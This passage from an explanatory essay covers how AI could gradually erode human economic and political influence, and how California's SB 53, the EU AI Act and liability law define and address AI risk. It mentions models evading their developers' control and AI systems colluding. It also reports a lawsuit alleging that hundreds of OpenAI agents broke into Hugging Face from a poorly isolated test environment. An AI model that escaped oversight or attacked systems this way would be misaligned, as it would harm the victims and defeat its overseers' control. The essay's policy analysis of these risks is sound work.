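If political influence instead takes a year to respond to an economic loss, and everything else stays the same, the equilibrium is still 4.5 points, but society never settles there. The loss goes from 1 point to 0.7, then 1.9, 1.2, 2.7 and 1.5, and the swings keep getting wider. Mooij and colleagues point out that systems that behave differently over time can share the same equilibrium equations.

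A reaction also helps only while it can change in response. In one example from Bongers and colleagues, two variables reinforce each other at full strength and a third counteracts them. The equations have a solution, but they have none once an intervention holds the third variable fixed. A government that limited strikes and protests to their present level would likewise remove the restraint on the strong loop.

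### Why resistance might weaken

Jedlička is right about the emphasis of the gradual scenarios but somewhat overstates the criticism. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several counter-reactions, including taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect most of these to be only stopgaps, and explain why.

Competition can discourage companies and countries from keeping people in charge. A company that does so may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose power to countries where people have less say. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. AI developers face similar pressures. An international agreement could reduce these pressures, though Kulveit and colleagues doubt that cooperation would be easy to sustain.

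Another reason is that resistance depends on the influence people are losing. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. An automated security force would obey, and could detect and stop a protest before it grew. Jedlička treats this as an assumption that keeps conflict out of the story. The assumption is more plausible late in the process than early, because a state has to build such a force while it still relies on people who could object.

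The equations can include this idea if c shrinks as political influence declines. Suppose c starts at 0.3 and falls in proportion, so that it is 0.15 when people have lost half their political influence and 0 when they have none. The results then depend on the size of the first loss:

| First loss (d) | Economic loss with constant c | Economic loss with shrinking c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Settles at 4.5 | Settles at 4.9 |
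| 3 points | Settles at 13.6 | Settles at 20.5 |
| 4 points | Settles at 18.2 | Grows until political influence runs out |

If c shrinks, the equations have no equilibrium for any first loss above about 3.4 points. With a first loss of 4 points, the economic loss reaches 28 points after 20 years. By then it is growing by only about 0.7 points a year, more slowly than at the start, so an observer might miss the danger and think resistance was working.

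For a first loss of 1 point, a second equilibrium at 56 points acts as a point of no return. If a war or an emergency government temporarily pushed the economic loss to 50, people would recover their influence afterward, but at 60 the decline would continue by itself. A temporary event could therefore have a permanent effect, which cannot happen in the model with a constant c.

History does not show which version is more accurate. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that an uprising can strengthen those in power if they suppress it. Society might also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupts it. The examples show that people often resist, so c is probably above zero, but they don't show that it would be large enough or would last. Opposition also might not restore anyone's influence, and a violent conflict could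 give a government a reason to automate its security forces sooner.

### Measuring the arrows

The disagreement depends on the sizes of a, b and c, which neither paper estimates, but Kulveit and colleagues propose quantities to monitor. For the economy, these include AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they suggest the proportion of popular content that AI produces. For the state, they suggest the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them, and the role of AI in courts and security forces.

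Such figures would measure how far AI has spread, but giving AI a large role doesn't always reduce human influence. A company director who uses AI to analyse every decision may have more control than before. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question, along with where the tipping points lie.

Sharma and colleagues already measure disempowerment on a smaller scale, by rating conversations for whether individual users hand over their beliefs and decisions to Claude. The resulting rates might help with the arrows to and from culture, but they do not show whether voters or workers are losing influence as a group.

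Even with good measurements of economic and political influence, researchers could not tell how strongly each affects the other, because both could decline together for other reasons. They need events that change one for reasons unrelated to the other. A jump in world oil prices gives some governments income that does not come from their citizens, so researchers could check whether those governments then become less responsive to voters. A sudden extension of voting rights could show how political influence affects wages.

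The estimates would have to be precise if the loop is strong. If ab is estimated at 0.9, the estimated total economic loss is 10d. If the true value of ab is 10% lower, the total is 5.3d, and if it is 10% higher, the total is 100d. When ab is estimated at around 0.3, errors of the same size hardly matter, as the total stays between 1.37d and 1.49d.

Estimates based on past data may also be too low, because the governments and companies in that data still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. If they are right, a and b will grow as automation spreads, and researchers will have to keep re-estimating them.

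## Legal definitions of large-scale AI risk in California and the EU

Measuring how AI changes people's influence over the economy and the state would take years of costly research. Developers have little reason to pay for it unless the law requires them to study such harms. California and the European Union both require the largest developers to assess risks from their systems, but only risks that fit each law's definition.

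### California's single-incident test

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

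AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, gives the full text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses of over $1 billion, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must do one of three things:

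- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The deaths, too, almost certainly have to come from a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the words "single incident" apply only to property damage, which comes just before them. But the three kinds of conduct depend on the same phrase, so under that reading they would also apply only to property damage, and any 51 deaths would count, whatever the model had done.

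Suppose an AI agent acting without oversight commits 600 unrelated thefts of $2 million each over a year. The total loss is $1.2 billion, but no theft comes near the threshold. A single theft of $1.1 billion would exceed it, even though the loss is smaller. SB 53 does not define "incident", so the Attorney General could try to treat a coordinated series of thefts as one incident. This argument would be harder to make if the thefts had nothing in common except the model.

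The definition also leaves out most of what the cybercrime models measure, because those models add up a year's attacks, and people direct the attacks. A developer could calculate that its AI model adds $2 billion a year to ransomware losses and still have no catastrophic risk to report.

Slower harms are further outside the definition. When ten employers reject the same applicant, or two petrol stations' pricing programs keep prices high, no incident is large enough to qualify and none of the listed conduct occurs. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, a developer would have to consider an attack on power grids that its model might launch on its own, but not the years of growing distrust that leave society unable to recover. Even a stock market crash alone would not count, because the Act excludes losses in the value of equity.

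SB 53's causal standard, however, is less strict than the but-for test, because a model can materially contribute to a harm that other factors might have caused anyway. The Act exempts information only if people could get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's AI gives the same ones.

An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Lowering it to 50 did not extend the definition to harms that never occur in one incident. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that determine which models and developers the Act covers, but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

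### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the companies and products that use the models. The definition sets no threshold of deaths or damage and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

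Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which explains the definition, lists examples including harm to democratic processes, harm to economic security, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. A harm with no proximate cause could fit this wording, especially if it comes from wide reliance on the same model.

The main obstacle in the definition is that a risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The pymetrics hiring models fall outside the definition because they are not general-purpose models. If employers used a leading language model instead, its developer could still argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities because older models reject the same applicants.

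The EU amended the Act in July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The amendment added definitions of small and medium-sized companies and rewrote the definition of a safety component, but left the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and which appeared in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, under which a risk can enter a developer's assessment in two ways.

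The Code automatically treats four risks as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must list other possible risks, including risks to society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. The Code's examples include public mental health, economic security, discrimination and the concentration of power. It also tells developers to consider whether a risk could cascade or become irreversible, and whether it could arise from AI systems interacting or "colluding".

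A developer must consider the kinds of harm that Li and colleagues or Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it has to do risk modelling only for those it concludes are systemic risks from its own model. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

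Measure 3.3 of the Code requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" for each risk they identify. The risk models must build on the developer's scenarios and take account of the evidence it has gathered. The Code does not prescribe causal graphs or any other technique. Its glossary describes risk modelling as a structured way of "specifying pathways" by which a risk from an AI model might become a harm. This description allows several pathways at once, or a pathway that loops back, but a developer could also comply by specifying a single line from model to harm. Since the most advanced quantitative models of AI risk cover deliberate misuse, the "state of the art" requirement gives little guidance on modelling harms that develop more slowly.

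A separate measure requires an estimate of probability and severity, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. A developer can therefore include harms that nobody can quantify, and can assess a feedback loop without estimating how strong it is.

Another difficulty is that each developer decides whether the risks from its own model are acceptable. If the ten firms developed AI assistants, each could truthfully report that withdrawing its own assistant would change nothing. No developer has its rivals' data, but the EU's AI Office receives all the reports and could examine the combined effect.

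### Records of AI incidents

The Code lists incident databases among the sources developers may use as evidence for their risk models. The largest public collection, the AI Incident Database, has indexed more than 1,200 cases since 2020, mostly from news reports. Hoffmann (2025) analysed it in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

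CSET's researchers code each case by tracing a "chain of harm", the series of events from the use of an AI system to the damage. They count a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases, then checked them against another 200 chosen at random. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which the use of AI in a particular setting has unintended consequences.

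Integration harm comes closest to structural risk because it can occur without a malfunction. But a coder must still be able to trace a causal chain, and Hoffmann suspects that the database underrepresents this type of harm because journalists prefer more dramatic stories. Some harms are hard to record in the database because they do not occur as separate events. Hoffmann's examples are the effects of AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI, and AI companions' influence on human relationships.

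Even if chatbots made many people slightly lonelier, a coder could not trace any one person's loneliness to a chatbot, so the database might record a few extreme cases and miss the rest. Hoffmann suggests the six mechanisms as a starting point for the risk modelling that the Code requires. They are useful for that, but a developer who relied on them alone would leave the same kinds of harm out of its models.

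The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a broader definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events", can involve more than one AI system, and can lead to harm directly or indirectly. Harm to communities counts, as does harm to health, property, rights, infrastructure or the environment. The definitions give different results for cases like those in earlier sections:

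| Case | SB 53 catastrophic risk | EU systemic risk | CSET's direct link | OECD incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model attacks a power grid by itself and destroys $2 billion of property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uber's test car kills a pedestrian | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ten employers' algorithms reject the same person | No | Only if they use an advanced general-purpose model | Perhaps single decisions, but not the pattern | Possibly |
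| Two pricing programs keep petrol expensive | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Chatbots make many users slightly lonelier | No | Possibly, as a risk to mental health | No | Possibly |

The OECD's definition can include gradual harms, but someone still has to notice them. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news reports, which rarely cover changes too small for any individual to detect. Surveys and trials that follow people over time provide better evidence of such harms.

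### Market-share liability

Courts can also make developers attend to a harm by holding them liable for it. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law assumes traceable chains of causes and identifiable human agents, which AI harms often lack. Courts have sometimes relaxed these requirements. The best-known American example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980.

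Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Sindell developed tumours as an adult and blamed the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, often to the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. She would have lost under the ordinary rule, which required her to show that a particular company had caused her illness.

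The court allowed her to sue if she brought in the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

The rule may make a company pay for an injury it did not cause, but the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm, and a company sold 30% of the pills. It probably caused about 300 of the injuries, or $300 million of harm. If all the women sue successfully, it pays each of them $300,000, or $300 million in total.

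Market-share liability works only if everyone's product is equally dangerous. Suppose two chatbots each have half the market, and one harms one user in 1,000 while the other harms three. The safer one causes a quarter of the harm, but its developer would pay half the damages. That developer also wouldn't gain much by making its chatbot safer, because each dollar of harm prevented would save it only 50 cents. Several courts have refused to apply market-share liability to asbestos because some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others.

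For the rule to fit AI, people would also have to be able to recognise the injury as caused by AI. DES was linked to a cancer that is otherwise very rare in young women, whereas loneliness and unemployment have many causes. The developers would have to be at fault in some way, and those being sued would have to make up most of the market. A good candidate is a fraud in which criminals clone a relative's voice and the victim cannot tell which of several similar tools they used.

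Most harms without a proximate cause pose a different problem from *Sindell*, where one company had made the pills and its conduct would have passed the but-for test if anyone could have identified the company. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot usually knows which chatbot it was but can't show that it caused the dependence. In the ten-firm case, everyone knows which firms adopted the tool, but no single adoption made the difference.

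Dividing the damages among the firms could still change their behaviour. Suppose that adopting the tool saves each of ten firms $10 million, and that the smallest gain each firm will accept rises in $1 million steps, from $1 million for the first firm to $10 million for the tenth. If six or more firms adopt, they cause $60 million of harm and must split the damages equally. If all ten adopt, each pays $6 million and keeps $4 million, which is enough for only four of them. With fewer adopters each would pay more, so in any group of six or more, some firms would choose not to adopt. Five firms can adopt without causing harm or paying damages, but a sixth would not join because its $10 million share would cancel its saving. The rule therefore prevents the harm in this example, even though no single firm would pass the but-for test if all ten adopted. For this to work, the firms must foresee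 the damages, and a court must first decide that adopting a lawful tool was wrong.

Tran discusses compensation funds as an alternative, modeled on schemes such as those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Companies or governments pay into a pool, and victims can claim without proving which company was at fault. Administrators still have to establish who the victims are and how much they lost. Tran notes that insurance has worked poorly for slow and collective harms such as environmental damage, where both are hard to establish. A flat contribution also gives companies little reason to reduce the harm.

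### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first major lawsuit over the conduct of AI agents raises few of these difficulties. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack involving hundreds of AI agents over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

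As with the DES makers, it could be very hard to establish how much each agent contributed. But the state does not need to know, because OpenAI ran all of them. In a causal graph, the company's decisions about testing and monitoring are a common cause of everything the agents did. If the allegations are true, a properly isolated test environment would probably have prevented the attack, so OpenAI's conduct passes the but-for test.

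The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which has a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. The Attorney General wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If other companies take the same risks, that is a reason for rules that cover all of them, but it makes this attack no less preventable.

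Public nuisance law can also reach more diffuse harms. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a judgment against three lead paint companies without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house. The companies had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. A state that sued AI developers over a gradual harm would probably need similar evidence of what the developers knew.

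### Clear events and slow harms

Definitions that depend on an incident are easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a company met a deadline that started with an event. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a deadline would not work for a harm like people losing influence over their government, because nobody could say on which day a developer should have discovered it.

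Counting deaths over a whole year instead of in a single incident would cover more harms, but the added harms could be much harder to detect than an incident with 51 victims. Suppose 100,000 of an AI system's users die of a certain cause every year, and the system raises that number by 0.1%. The extra 100 deaths are twice California's threshold. But chance alone typically changes such a total by about 300 deaths from one year to the next, so neither the developer nor the state could tell from the total whether the law applied.

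*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that risk-based AI laws assume a system leads directly to a harm. In practice, companies adapt to the rules, so a harm may reappear where regulators are not looking, even as compliance improves. Paz thinks better risk categories cannot solve this, because risk comes from interactions and is not a fixed property of a system.

This criticism fits SB 53 better than the EU's rules, since the Code explicitly mentions cascades and interactions between AI systems. Paz objects to fixed categories but recommends causal models, along with simulations for testing a policy before a government adopts it. The paper's case is largely theoretical, and a regulator who accepted it would still have to decide what to require of a particular company and by when.

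Lawmakers can define risk differently for a duty to investigate, because only reporting duties and penalties need a clear event. The Code already sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a separate, broader duty to look for systemic risks. California could keep its single-incident test for emergencies and also require large developers to study a few named harms over a year or more of use. The state would have to choose the harms, because developers would have little reason to pick the ones most likely to count against their products.
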